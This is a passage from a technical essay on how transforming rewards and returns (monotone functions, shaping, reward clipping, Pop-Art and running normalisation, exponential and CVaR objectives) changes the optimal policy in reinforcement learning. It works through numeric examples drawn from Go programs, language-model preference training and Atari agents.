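If the starting state varies but the agent can see it and can use any policy, the result still holds, because the agent can follow the best trajectory from each start. It may fail if one limited policy has to handle every start. Suppose an agent gets one of two tasks with equal probability. Network A scores 11 on the first and 0 on the second, and network B scores 5 on both. As in the coin toss, A has the higher average score, but B has the higher average square root. Neither network takes any risk within a task, but the random choice of task makes A's score uncertain. A network that could score 11 on the first task and 5 on the second would be better than both under any strictly increasing function.

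Language models face this problem because a single network answers every question. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) trained a model with direct preference optimisation, a common method that learns from people's choices between two answers, and tracked it on 100 held-out examples. Training reduced the average loss, which measures how badly the model fits the choices, but it traded a worse fit on some prompts for a better fit on others. The loss ended higher than it started on 27 per cent of the prompts.

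A function can change these trade-offs even when it acts on each task's average. Suppose a model can end up with success rates of 90 and 20 per cent on two questions, or 50 per cent on both. The first pair has the higher average, 55 per cent against 50. But if we take the natural logarithm of each success rate before averaging, we get −0.86 for the first pair and −0.69 for the second, so the balanced model is better, even though the logarithm is harmless on either question alone.

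Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several training methods have such a function built in. In one of them, the programmer samples answers to a question until a set number are correct, and then trains the model on those. This follows the slope of the logarithm of the success rate p, which is the slope of p divided by p. At a success rate of 20 per cent, an improvement counts five times as much as it would under the plain average, and at 90 per cent it counts only 1.1 times as much. The method therefore favours hard questions, although nobody wrote that preference into the reward. (GRPO, a widely used algorithm for language models, comes close to using the arcsine of the square root of p instead.)

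Davis and Recht call the choice of function "superfluous" if the model is flexible enough to reach the global optimum, since it would then answer every question correctly. With a single question, maximizing any of the functions is the same problem. With many questions and a limited model, Davis and Recht say the practical effects of the choice are hard to guess, and they see no reason to prefer any function to the plain success rate.

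### Only two possible outcomes

A strictly increasing function of the final score is also harmless if an episode can end in only two ways, such as pass and fail, even when the environment isn't deterministic. With only two possible scores, every such function is a positive affine transformation, because a straight line goes through any two points and rises if the second is higher. For scores of 0 and 1, the line is f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)]x.

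To see what happens with more outcomes, list the possible returns in order, g₀ < g₁ < g₂ and so on. To work out the average of f(G), start from the lowest score and add each gap, multiplied by the chance of getting past it:

f(g₀) + [f(g₁) − f(g₀)] × P(G ≥ g₁) + [f(g₂) − f(g₁)] × P(G ≥ g₂) + …

When the only outcomes are pass and fail, the average value of f rises with the chance of passing, however far f puts passing above failing. So f preserves the whole ranking of policies, even with noise, hidden information or a limited set of policies. With a regulariser, f can change the ranking, because it can widen the gap between passing and failing relative to the regularisation term.

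With three outcomes, the ratio of the gaps between adjacent scores starts to matter. If a chess player gets 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, a sure draw is better than a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of losing. Squaring the scores reduces the draw to ¼, which makes the gamble better.

A task that seems to have two outcomes may have more. In their experiments with language models, de Vries and colleagues subtracted 0.1 for formatting errors, so an answer could be right, wrong or badly formatted. Discounting can also create extra outcomes. At γ = 0.99, a win worth 1 has a return of 0.90 after ten steps and 0.61 after fifty. The exception also does not cover functions of the success rate, like the logarithm above, because a rate can take any value between 0 and 1.

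It also follows from the formula that one policy beats another under every strictly increasing function if it is at least as likely to reach every level and more likely to reach at least one. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. For example, a policy that gets 11 with probability 60 per cent and 5 with probability 20 per cent beats one that gets 11 with probability 50 per cent and 5 with probability 20 per cent. If neither policy dominates, some functions favour one and some the other. The coin toss is more likely than the sure 5 to reach 11 but less likely to reach 5, so which is better depends on the gaps. In a deterministic environment, the policy that always gets G* dominates every policy that sometimes gets less.

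### Winning at Go, or winning by a lot

In the board game Go, two players surround territory with stones, and the player with more points at the end wins. The rules are deterministic, and both players see the whole board. If both played perfectly, each would choose the move with the best guaranteed margin. That choice depends only on the order of the margins, so applying a strictly increasing function to them wouldn't change it. But no program can search a full-sized game to the end, and the opponent's moves are uncertain. A program has to estimate averages over many possible continuations, so in practice each move is a lottery over final margins.

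DeepMind's AlphaGo and the programs that followed it learned from a reward that depended only on winning or losing. This reward is flat as a function of the final margin, except for a jump at zero. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) report in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* that, as a result, when ahead, these programs play weaker moves and often win by only a few points. They also play badly in handicap games, where one side starts with a large advantage.

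It might seem better to train the program on the margin itself. Morandin and colleagues point out that a small chance of a huge win could then outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. Here is an example with two moves:

| | Quiet move | Bold move |
|---|---|---|
| Possible results | wins by 0.5 with probability 95%, otherwise loses by 0.5 | wins by 40 with probability 30%, otherwise loses by 10 |
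| Chance of winning | 95% | 30% |
| Average margin | 0.45 | 5 |

A program that maximises its average margin should play the bold move, although it will probably lose the game. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested this by training Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, to predict the margin on a 9 × 9 board. After 1.4 million games against itself, it played fifteen games against a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, and lost fourteen. It had often been clearly ahead, but it lost because it tried to increase its margin in balanced positions instead of settling for a narrow win. It also seemed unwilling to sacrifice a few stones for a better result.

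Pasqualini and colleagues then compared it with a program trained on winning for a similar number of games. The program trained on the margin was about 1,500 Elo points weaker, so it would win less than one game in 5,000 against the other. The way it lost fits the explanation that it gave too much weight to large margins. The gap in strength is weaker evidence for this, because it comes from a single training run on a small board and because margins may be harder to learn from. The paper mentions the argument that a single point can change the winner and so make training unstable.

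KataGo, another Go program, combines the two objectives. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives its utility for a final margin x as

sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rises with the margin but flattens out far from x₀. Here b is the width of the board, and c, which was 0.5 at first and later 0.4, sets how much the margin counts. On a 19×19 board, with c = 0.5 and x₀ = 0, the quiet move in the table is worth 0.91 and the bold move −0.40, so KataGo would play the quiet one. It would also choose a certain win by 10 points (worth 1.15) over a certain win by half a point (worth 1.01), whereas a program that only counts wins would be indifferent.

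Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to its current estimate of the final margin. Without this, a program 60 points ahead would be on the flat part of the curve and would gain almost nothing from playing well. Because x₀ moves, the utility KataGo assigns to a given final margin changes during the game.

### What people's comparisons reveal

A program that learns a reward from people's choices between two courses of events may not learn enough to handle lotteries. If people make no mistakes, their choices reveal only the order of the returns. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the order is enough to find the best policy, because any learned return with the right order is a strictly increasing function of the true one. Skalse and colleagues point out that the order is not enough in a stochastic environment. It doesn't determine whether the prize in the coin toss is 11 or 9, and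 the best choice depends on that.

Surprisingly, people who make mistakes can reveal more. A common model assumes that they prefer outcome A to outcome B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B)))),

where β here measures how reliable they are. With β = 1, people choose an outcome that is better by 1 point 73 per cent of the time, and one that is better by 2 points 88 per cent of the time. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows the size of the gap, and the program can tell a prize of 11 from a prize of 9. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on having unlimited data.

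Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real choices work this way. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The model would treat both improvements as equally large, although the second matters far more. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so a program can't measure how often people choose each.

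They prove that when a limited model has to answer many prompts, no algorithm can always find the best attainable model from comparisons alone, even if the answers are deterministic. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B improves spelling and style on two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but model A is much better overall.

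Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected these amounts for over 25,000 pairs of answers. A model trained on them predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. The labellers reported that giving an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing.

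## Do the same rules hold for an agent that already cares about risk?

The rules are different for an agent that already cares about risk. Any positive affine transformation of the return leaves the best policy unchanged for an agent that maximises its average return, but a different set of changes is harmless when the designer has chosen a cautious objective, such as the average square root of the return.

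For agents that maximise the average of a utility u(G), the list follows from the earlier result that a utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. If we replace each return x with g(x), the agent's choices among lotteries stay the same exactly when u(g(x)) is a positive affine transformation of u(x). This gives ax + b again when u(x) = x, but a different set of changes when u is curved.

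### Constants and scales

Take exponential utility first, where the agent maximises the average of −e^(−αG). The risk coefficient α is positive for a cautious agent and larger for a more cautious one. Adding b to every return gives

−e^(−α(G + b)) = e^(−αb) × (−e^(−αG)).

Suppose an agent has utility −e^(−αG), where G is the return. Adding b to every return multiplies the utility by e^(−αb), which is positive and the same for every outcome, so the agent's choices don't change. Multiplying every return by a changes the utility to −e^(−(aα)G), which is the utility of an agent with coefficient aα.

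With α = 0.1, the coin toss for 11 has a certainty equivalent of 4.06, so the agent takes a sure 5. If a programmer divides all rewards by 10, the agent behaves as if α were 0.01. The toss is then worth 5.35 on the original scale, so the agent gambles. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that the certainty equivalent approaches the plain average as the coefficient approaches zero. Dividing the rewards by ever larger numbers therefore makes a cautious agent behave more and more like a standard one.

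A small rescaling may leave the best policy unchanged. The toss and the sure 5 are equally good at a coefficient of about 0.033, so the agent still takes the 5 if the rewards are halved, but not if they are divided by four. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, prove that the best policy is always constant over whole intervals of the coefficient. They also point out that dependence on scale is awkward in finance, where the same outcome can be expressed in different currencies. A programmer who divides the rewards by 10 can keep the best policy unchanged by multiplying the coefficient α by 10.

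Scaling the returns also changes the attitude to risk of an agent that maximises the mean minus β/2 times the variance. Adding a constant to the returns doesn't affect the variance, but multiplying them by a > 0 multiplies the mean by a and the variance by a², which has the same effect as replacing β with aβ.

For power and logarithmic utility, the reverse is true. Since √(aG) = √a × √G and log(aG) = log a + log G, rescaling has no effect on choices, but adding a constant can change them. Offered a sure 9 or an even chance of 4 or 16, an agent with logarithmic utility takes the 9, because the gamble's certainty equivalent is 8. If we add 20 to every outcome, it chooses between a sure 29 and a gamble with a certainty equivalent of √(24 × 36) ≈ 29.4, and it takes the gamble. A negative constant can push returns below zero, where the logarithm is undefined. Squaring every return also leaves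 the logarithmic agent's choices unchanged, because log G² = 2 log G.

Some objectives are not averages of a utility, such as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction τ of episodes. With τ = 0.8, the worst 80 per cent of coin tosses are the 50 per cent that give 0 and another 30 per cent that give 11, so the CVaR is 0.3 × 11/0.8 = 4.125. A positive affine transformation keeps the same episodes in the worst fraction and turns their average m into am + b, so no comparison changes. Taking square roots of the returns can change a comparison. The agent originally prefers the toss to a sure 4, but after the square roots the toss has a CVaR of 1.24 and the sure 4 has a CVaR of 2, so it prefers the sure 4.

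The median is the middle return when all episodes are sorted from worst to best. Any strictly increasing function f of the return G keeps that order, so the median of f(G) is f applied to the median of G, and an agent that maximises the median makes the same choices. The same holds for other quantiles, such as the return that 10 per cent of episodes fall below. But an agent that maximises the median pays little attention to the size of gains and losses. It prefers a 51 per cent chance of 6, with a loss of 1,000 otherwise, to a sure 5.

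Finally, a designer may want the best chance of reaching a fixed target. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues give the example of a farmer who worries about a harvest below 2 tons. If the farmer starts recording harvests in kilograms but leaves the target at 2, a harvest of 1.5 tons is recorded as 1,500 and counts as a success.

| Objective | Add a constant to every return | Multiply every return by a positive number | Apply any strictly increasing function |
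|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | harmless | harmless | can change choices |
| Exponential utility | harmless | can change choices | can change choices |
| Mean minus a variance penalty | harmless | can change choices | can change choices |
| Power or logarithmic utility | can change choices | harmless | can change choices |
| CVaR | harmless | harmless | can change choices |
| Median | harmless | harmless | harmless |
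| Chance of reaching a fixed target | can change choices | can change choices | can change choices |

The constant in the table is one that every episode receives in full, whatever its length.

### Shaping and redistribution

Potential-based shaping, with end potentials of zero, lowers the return of every episode from a start state s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀). If there is only one start state, shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged for any objective that ranks policies the same way after a constant is added to every return, but it may change the best policy for other objectives. For example, the logarithmic agent prefers a sure 9 to a gamble for 4 or 16, but if the designer gives the start state a potential of −20, every return rises by 20 and the agent switches to the gamble.

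A simple fix is to leave the term −Φ(s₀) out of the first bonus. The bonuses then cancel completely, and each episode has the same return as before, so the best policy is unchanged under any objective. This is equivalent to using a potential that is zero at the first step and Φ(s) afterwards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Devlin and Kudenko with showing in 2012 that potentials may vary with time. It also describes a method called PIES, which shrinks the bonuses to zero by the end of training. That should work for any objective too, because the agent finishes training on the original reward.

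With several start states, shaping can change a risk-averse agent's choices where it would not change a standard agent's. Suppose an agent starts at A or B with equal probability and can see which. At B it gets 20. At A it chooses between a sure 5 and the coin toss for 11. It maximises CVaR with τ = 0.5. The worst half of its episodes are the ones from A, so it gambles there, because the coin toss averages 5.5 and the sure option gives 5.

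Now the designer gives B a potential of 17 and A a potential of 0, which lowers the return from B to 3. If the agent gambles at A, a quarter of all episodes give 0, and the worst half of episodes averages 1.5. If it takes the sure 5, the worst half consists of the episodes from B and averages 3. The agent should now take the sure 5 at A, although nothing at A has changed. Giving all start states the same potential prevents this.

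Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes keeps the average but changes the spread, so it is harmless only for the first row of the table. Paying 5.5 for both heads and tails raises the toss's certainty equivalent under the square root from 2.75 to 5.5, so the agent then prefers the toss to the sure 5. Programmers make the same change when they replace a noisy reward with its average to make learning steadier. This does not harm a standard agent, but it hides from a cautious agent the risk it is supposed to avoid.

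### Can an ordinary reward make an agent cautious?

In their work on Markovian rewards, Skalse and Abate proved that, in general, replacing the reward can produce only affine functions of the original return. So we generally can't keep standard reinforcement-learning software and put the caution into the rewards by finding a new reward whose return is, say, the square root of the old one.

The result applies to tasks that never end, with a discount factor of at least 0.5 and rewards that depend on the state and the action. If two such rewards put all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order by return, then one return is a positive affine transformation of the other. So no such reward can have a return that equals an exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the original return.

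The order alone is enough because discounted sums produce a great many outcomes. If there were only a few, their order would not determine the sizes of the gaps between them. But with γ = 0.5 and rewards of 0 and 1, the returns fill the whole range from 0 to 2, just as binary digits can represent any number. This leaves little room to stretch one part of the scale without changing the order.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether γ has to be as high as 0.5, but their result fails when γ is very low. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. When two sequences of rewards differ, the one with the larger reward at the first difference always has the higher return. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.4 therefore leaves the ordering of trajectories unchanged, although the change is not affine. This exception matters little in practice because γ is usually 0.9 or more.

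A more useful exception arises because the theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that a given environment can't produce. If the environment is shaped like a tree, so that only one route leads to each state, and rewards stop at the ends of the branches, a designer can change the rewards to make the new return any function of the old one. In the coin toss, for example, the designer can replace 11 and 5 with their square roots, 3.32 and 2.24. Skalse and Abate object that in larger environments this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the new reward would not lead to the same behaviour in a different one. They also note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal, but the designer must already know the policy to write that reward.

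The obstacle is that the best action can depend on past rewards, as with the person who had already earned €1,000. Suppose an agent maximises the average square root of its total reward. It first receives 0 or 20 by chance, then chooses between a sure 5 and the coin toss for 11.

| Earlier gain | Sure 5 | Coin toss for 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 = 2.24 | ½ × (√11 + √0) = 1.66 |
| 20 | √25 = 5.00 | ½ × (√31 + √20) = 5.02 |

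After a gain of 0 the agent should take the sure 5, and after a gain of 20 it should gamble. The better choice changes because the square root's Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion falls as the total grows, and the switch comes at a gain of 10.125. An ordinary reward for the two actions doesn't depend on what happened earlier. If it makes the gamble better after a gain of 20, it also does so after a gain of 0, so no such reward can make the right action strictly better in both cases.

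In this example, a policy that ignores the earlier gain can do almost as well as one that takes it into account. The best policy that ignores it always takes the 5 and has an average square root of 3.62, against 3.63 for the best policy overall. The difference grows as the stakes increase.

### Adding the reward so far to the state

The remedy is to make the reward so far part of the state. An ordinary reward can then treat the choice differently after a gain of 0 than after a gain of 20. Bäuerle and Ott used this method in 2011 to maximise CVaR. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call the added number the stock and work out which objectives it can handle.

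Without discounting, the reward for each step is f(new total) − f(old total). The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards sum to f(final total) − f(initial total), and the agent maximises the average of f(final total). After a gain of 20, the sure 5 gives a reward of 5.00 − 4.47 = 0.53 and the toss gives 0.55 on average. After a gain of 0, they give 2.24 and 1.66. A standard algorithm can learn both choices from these rewards. The scheme is the same as giving a reward of f(total) on the last step and adding potential-based shaping, with f(total so far) as the potential.

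Discounting complicates the bookkeeping. Ávila Pires and colleagues update the stock at each step by adding the reward and dividing by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 becomes a stock of 10 one step later, because 9 at the earlier step was worth as much as 10 is now. For the method to work, f must satisfy

f(γx) = k f(x) + (1 − k) f(0)

for some positive k, which has to be below 1 if γ is. The square root does, with k = √γ. The exponential does not, and Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward on this enlarged state can then stand in for the original objective. In tasks that never end, they also require that f is nowhere arbitrarily steep, which excludes the square root because of its slope near zero. Xie (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning in Continuous Time with Application to Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, adds two numbers to the state instead, the discounted reward so far and the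 current discount. This handles exponential utility as well.

CVaR takes one more step, because it is not the average of any function of the return. It is, however, the highest value over all thresholds c of

c + (average of min(G − c, 0)) / τ.

For the coin toss with τ = 0.8, the best threshold is c = 11, which gives 11 − 5.5/0.8 = 4.125, as before. For a fixed c, the expression contains an ordinary average, so a designer can find the best policy on the enlarged state for each threshold in a range and keep the best result.

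The stock also lets a designer specify an exact total reward. With f(x) = −|x| and a reward of 1 per apple, an agent that starts with a stock of −3 should collect three apples, and one that starts with −2 should collect two. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one neural network this way on the video game Pong, and it could aim for different final scores depending on its initial stock.

A larger problem is that the reward so far can take very many values, and the agent has to learn what to do at each of them. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues say that exact planning with an extra number like this is feasible only in very simple environments.

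### Why exponential utility doesn't need the extra number

With exponential utility, an earlier gain w drops out:

e^(−α(w + x)) = e^(−αw) × e^(−αx).

The gain multiplies the utility of every option by the same positive factor, so the agent makes the same choice after 0 as after 20. Howard and Matheson used this in 1972 to plan backwards from the end of an episode, as one does for a standard agent. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) sets out their method. The value V of a state after the last step is 0, and for earlier steps

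V(s) = the highest value, over actions a, of r(s, a) − (1/α) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) e^(−αV(s′)).

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The value is the immediate reward plus the certainty equivalent of the next state's value.

With α = 0.1, the coin toss is worth only 4.06, so the agent takes the sure 5. The even chance of 0 or 20 before that choice has a certainty equivalent of 5.66. Because a sure 5 raises every outcome by the same amount, the agent can add the two, and the whole episode is worth 10.66.

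Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the plain average and the average of an exponential utility are the only continuous objectives that step-by-step planning can optimize exactly in every environment with episodes of limited length and no discounting. This holds even for methods that track the whole distribution of returns. Such planning requires that adding a constant to all outcomes never reverses a preference, and that the objective satisfies the independence axiom. A continuous objective that satisfies the axiom is the average of some utility u. The first condition then requires u(x + b) to be a positive affine transformation of u(x) for every b, and only linear and exponential functions have that property.

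Power and logarithmic utility fail the first condition, while CVaR and the median pass it but fail the second. Suppose an agent in the example with the earlier gain maximises CVaR with τ = 0.5. At the choice itself, the toss has a CVaR of 0, so the agent takes the sure 5. But over whole episodes, the worst half are those with no earlier gain, and the agent raises their average from 5 to 5.5 by gambling after a gain of 0. The best plan at the start therefore includes a gamble that the agent would reject when it reached the choice. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, makes the general point that part of an optimal risk-sensitive policy may not be optimal on its own.

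Marthe, Bounan and colleagues use the easy case, exponential utility, to approximate the best policy for the harder cases, CVaR and the chance of missing a target. The best policy for exponential utility changes at only finitely many values of the coefficient, so they compute all of these policies and pick one that does well on the harder measure. The policy they pick is not always optimal, but the agent doesn't need to remember its reward so far.

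### Discounting changes the risk coefficient

Discounting shrinks later rewards and exponential utility is sensitive to scale, so the effective coefficient for a choice at step t is αγᵗ. Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 chooses between a sure 5 and a fresh coin toss for 11 at every step, forever. It takes the 5 while its effective coefficient is above 0.033, which is the case for the first eleven steps, and gambles at every step after that.

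The best policy can thus depend on the time as well as the state. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, explain that this happens because averages scale with the rewards and the exponential certainty equivalent does not. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, prove that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops changing after a finite number of steps. The rule it uses from then on is also optimal for a standard agent, as in the example.

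A designer who wants one fixed rule can keep the coefficient constant instead. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, build learning algorithms on a recursion that Porteus proposed in 1975. At each step, the agent takes the certainty equivalent of the next state's value, using the same coefficient every time, and then discounts it. In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a state with a reward of −10 at every step for ever. With γ = 0.9, a standard agent values the risky action at 0.92 and takes it. An agent using the recursion with a coefficient of 0.1 values it at −47.6 and takes the safe action.

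This recursion does not in general maximise the exponential utility of the discounted return. If the coin toss for 11 comes one step from now, the recursion gives 0.9 × 4.06 = 3.65. Discounting the prize to 9.9 before taking the certainty equivalent gives 3.77. An agent offered a sure 3.7 now would take it if it followed the recursion, but would wait for the toss if it maximised the exponential utility of the discounted return.

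## Which routine normalisations in deep reinforcement learning change the objective?

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to estimate values or choose actions, and these networks learn badly when the numbers they must predict vary a lot in size. The standard test bed is a set of 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed that with plain gradient descent, doubling the target values quadruples the updates to a network's lower layers. A step size that suits one game is then far too large or too small for another. Programmers therefore clip, rescale or compress the numbers, and some of these adjustments change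 what the agent maximises.

### Clipping every reward

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. During training, its designers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. Later agents usually clip each reward r to the interval from −1 to 1:

r′ = max(−1, min(1, r)).

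Atari scores change by whole numbers, so clipping rewards to [-1, 1] is the same as replacing each reward with its sign. "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" clipped rewards so that it could use one learning rate for seven games, but warned that this could affect performance because the agent can't tell a large reward from a small one.

Clipping acts on each step's reward, so it can change the best policy even when nothing is random. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns 25. If one route leads to three pellets and another to a ghost, the ghost route has the higher return, 1,600 against 75. After clipping, the pellet route has the higher return, 3 against 1. In effect, the agent maximises how often it scores. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already −1, 0 or 1.

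When outcomes are random, clipping rewards to the range −1 to 1 can make an agent too cautious or too reckless. A coin toss that gives a reward of 11 or 0 averages 5.5, which is better than a sure 5. After clipping, the toss averages 0.5 and the sure reward is 1, so the agent chooses the sure reward. Clipping also shrinks large losses. A gamble that gains 1 with probability 90 per cent and otherwise loses 100 averages −9.1. After clipping it averages 0.8, so the agent prefers it to a sure 0.

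DQN also clipped the errors in its value estimates to the same interval. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 with probability 10 per cent and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 10. If the current estimate is x, between 0 and 1, nine updates in ten lower it by an amount proportional to x. The tenth raises it by an amount proportional to 1, because the true error of about 100 is clipped to 1. These changes balance when 0.9x = 0.1, so the estimate settles at about 0.11 instead of 10. Clipping the rewards largely hides this problem by keeping the errors small. A programmer who stops clipping rewards should therefore stop clipping errors too, as van Hasselt and colleagues did in their experiments.

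Atari training also often ends the episode when the agent loses a life. Pohlen and colleagues remark that this makes agents risk-averse, since an action that ends the episode has no future value. Suppose a move earns 300 points but loses one of several lives, and the agent can expect 500 further points either way. In the real game the move is worth 800 points and avoiding it is worth 500, but in training the move is worth only 300, so the agent avoids it. Strictly, the agent is still risk-neutral, but it maximises a different expected return. This is the episode-length problem again, because the designer has cut off rewards that the agent would have received.

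Reward clipping is still common. The Atari experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) train on rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1 and evaluate on raw game scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) treats clipping as a form of hidden information, because rewards of 1 and 1,000 look the same to the agent even if they come from very different situations.

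### Rescaling the value targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to stop clipping without losing its benefits. Their method, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the numbers that the network has to predict. If Y is the value that the network should learn, the network trains on

(Y − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of these values. To read out a prediction g, the algorithm calculates σg + μ.

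Changing μ and σ alone would change every prediction, so Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer at the same time. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 2 and the network's output for some state is 1.5, which represents a prediction of 2 × 1.5 + 10 = 13. If μ rises to 20 and σ to 5, Pop-Art changes the last layer so that the output becomes −1.4, because 5 × (−1.4) + 20 is still 13. For a last layer with weights W and bias b, the new weights are σW/σ_new and the new bias is (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

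To test this adjustment, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into decimal, and showed it the number 65,535 once every thousand samples. Rescaling without the adjustment caused large errors after each 65,535, because the new scale disturbed all the other predictions. With the adjustment, the network learned much better.

Pop-Art doesn't change the objective, because a positive affine transformation of a set of values transforms their average in the same way. With μ = 5 and σ = 5, the two results of the coin toss become 1.2 and −1. Their average is 0.1, which converts back to 5 × 0.1 + 5 = 5.5, the correct average.

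Pop-Art made the size of the network's updates much more stable. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical update size in each of the 57 games. Across 95 per cent of the games, it varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping, almost 10,000 with clipping, and less than 100 with Pop-Art. Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score was 0.4 per cent and the mean 34 per cent, both in favour of Pop-Art.

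Pop-Art preserves the objective, but optimising that objective does not always lead to the best score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more than the agent trained on clipped rewards. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly and advance to the next level, which earns many points at once, but the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the discount factor of 0.99 is partly responsible, because it made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. In this game, clipping happened to offset the error from discounting.

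*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) shows how much the scales differ between games. The running mean rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never above 15 in Bowling. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the size of each update, seems to cancel much of this difference when an agent learns a single value function.

### Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation

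In robotics and other continuous control, programmers more often rescale the rewards themselves. The usual recipe keeps a running sum S, which it multiplies by γ and increases by the new reward at each step, and tracks the variance of S. It then gives the agent

r′ = clip(r / √(variance of S + ε), −10, 10),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The library Stable-Baselines3 clips at ±10 by default, while the reward wrapper in Gymnasium, the standard interface to training environments, only divides. Neither subtracts the mean, which avoids the episode-length problem.

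Once the divisor has settled, dividing rewards by it leaves the best policy unchanged, unless the agent also has an entropy bonus with a fixed weight. In that case the divisor acts as a temperature, and a larger divisor gives the entropy bonus more weight relative to the reward. While the divisor is still changing, rewards at different times are scaled differently, which can change which policy is best. If the divisor rises from 1 to 2 within an episode, a reward of 5 now and a reward of 8 slightly later become 5 and 4, so the larger reward becomes the smaller one.

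The clip at ±10 matters when rewards are rare. Suppose almost every step earns 0, and an episode ends when the agent finds a prize of 100 or 200, each found once in 2,000 steps. The variance of S is then about (100² + 200²)/2,000 = 25, so the standard deviation is about 5. Dividing the prizes by 5 gives 20 and 40, and clipping turns both into 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer the larger prize.

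Dividing returns by their standard deviation also causes a problem when rewards are rare. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that the standard deviation is then small, so the division magnifies noise and makes the policy settle too early. Their agent, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, instead divides returns by the gap S between their 5th and 95th percentiles, and only if S is above 1. Its entropy bonus has a fixed weight of 0.0003. If S is 1,000, this is equivalent to a weight of 0.3 on the original scale, but if S is 0.5, the weight stays at 0.0003. The division does not change how policies rank by return, but it does change how much return the agent will give up for a more random policy.

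The divisor must also be the same in every state. In *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to control a drone in a pursuit task. The candidate actions in each state had almost equal rewards, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted the candidates' mean reward and divided by their standard deviation. They argue that this preserves the best policy, but they prove it by treating the mean and standard deviation as the same in neighbouring states.

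Without that assumption, the best policy can change, even if nothing is random. Suppose action X earns 1 and leads to a state where every action earns 0, while action Y earns 0 and leads to a state where one action earns 10 and the other earns 0. With γ = 0.9, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 9. After the normalisation, X earns 1 and then 0, for a total of 1. Y earns −1 and then 1, for a total of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the agent should now choose X. The normalisation is harmless if actions don't affect later states, and it may do little harm if the statistics change slowly, as Zhao and colleagues assume for their drone.

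### Compressing the values

Pohlen and colleagues took a different approach to large scores. They let the network store a compressed version of each value, using the function

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx, with ε = 0.01.

It behaves roughly like a square root, treats losses as the mirror image of gains, and turns a value of 10,000 into about 199. The small term εx makes it possible to undo the function without magnifying errors too much. The learning rule, which they call the transformed Bellman operator, has four steps:

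1. Take the stored value of the best action in the next state and undo h.
2. Multiply by γ and add the reward.
3. Apply h to the result.
4. Move the stored value of the current action towards this number.

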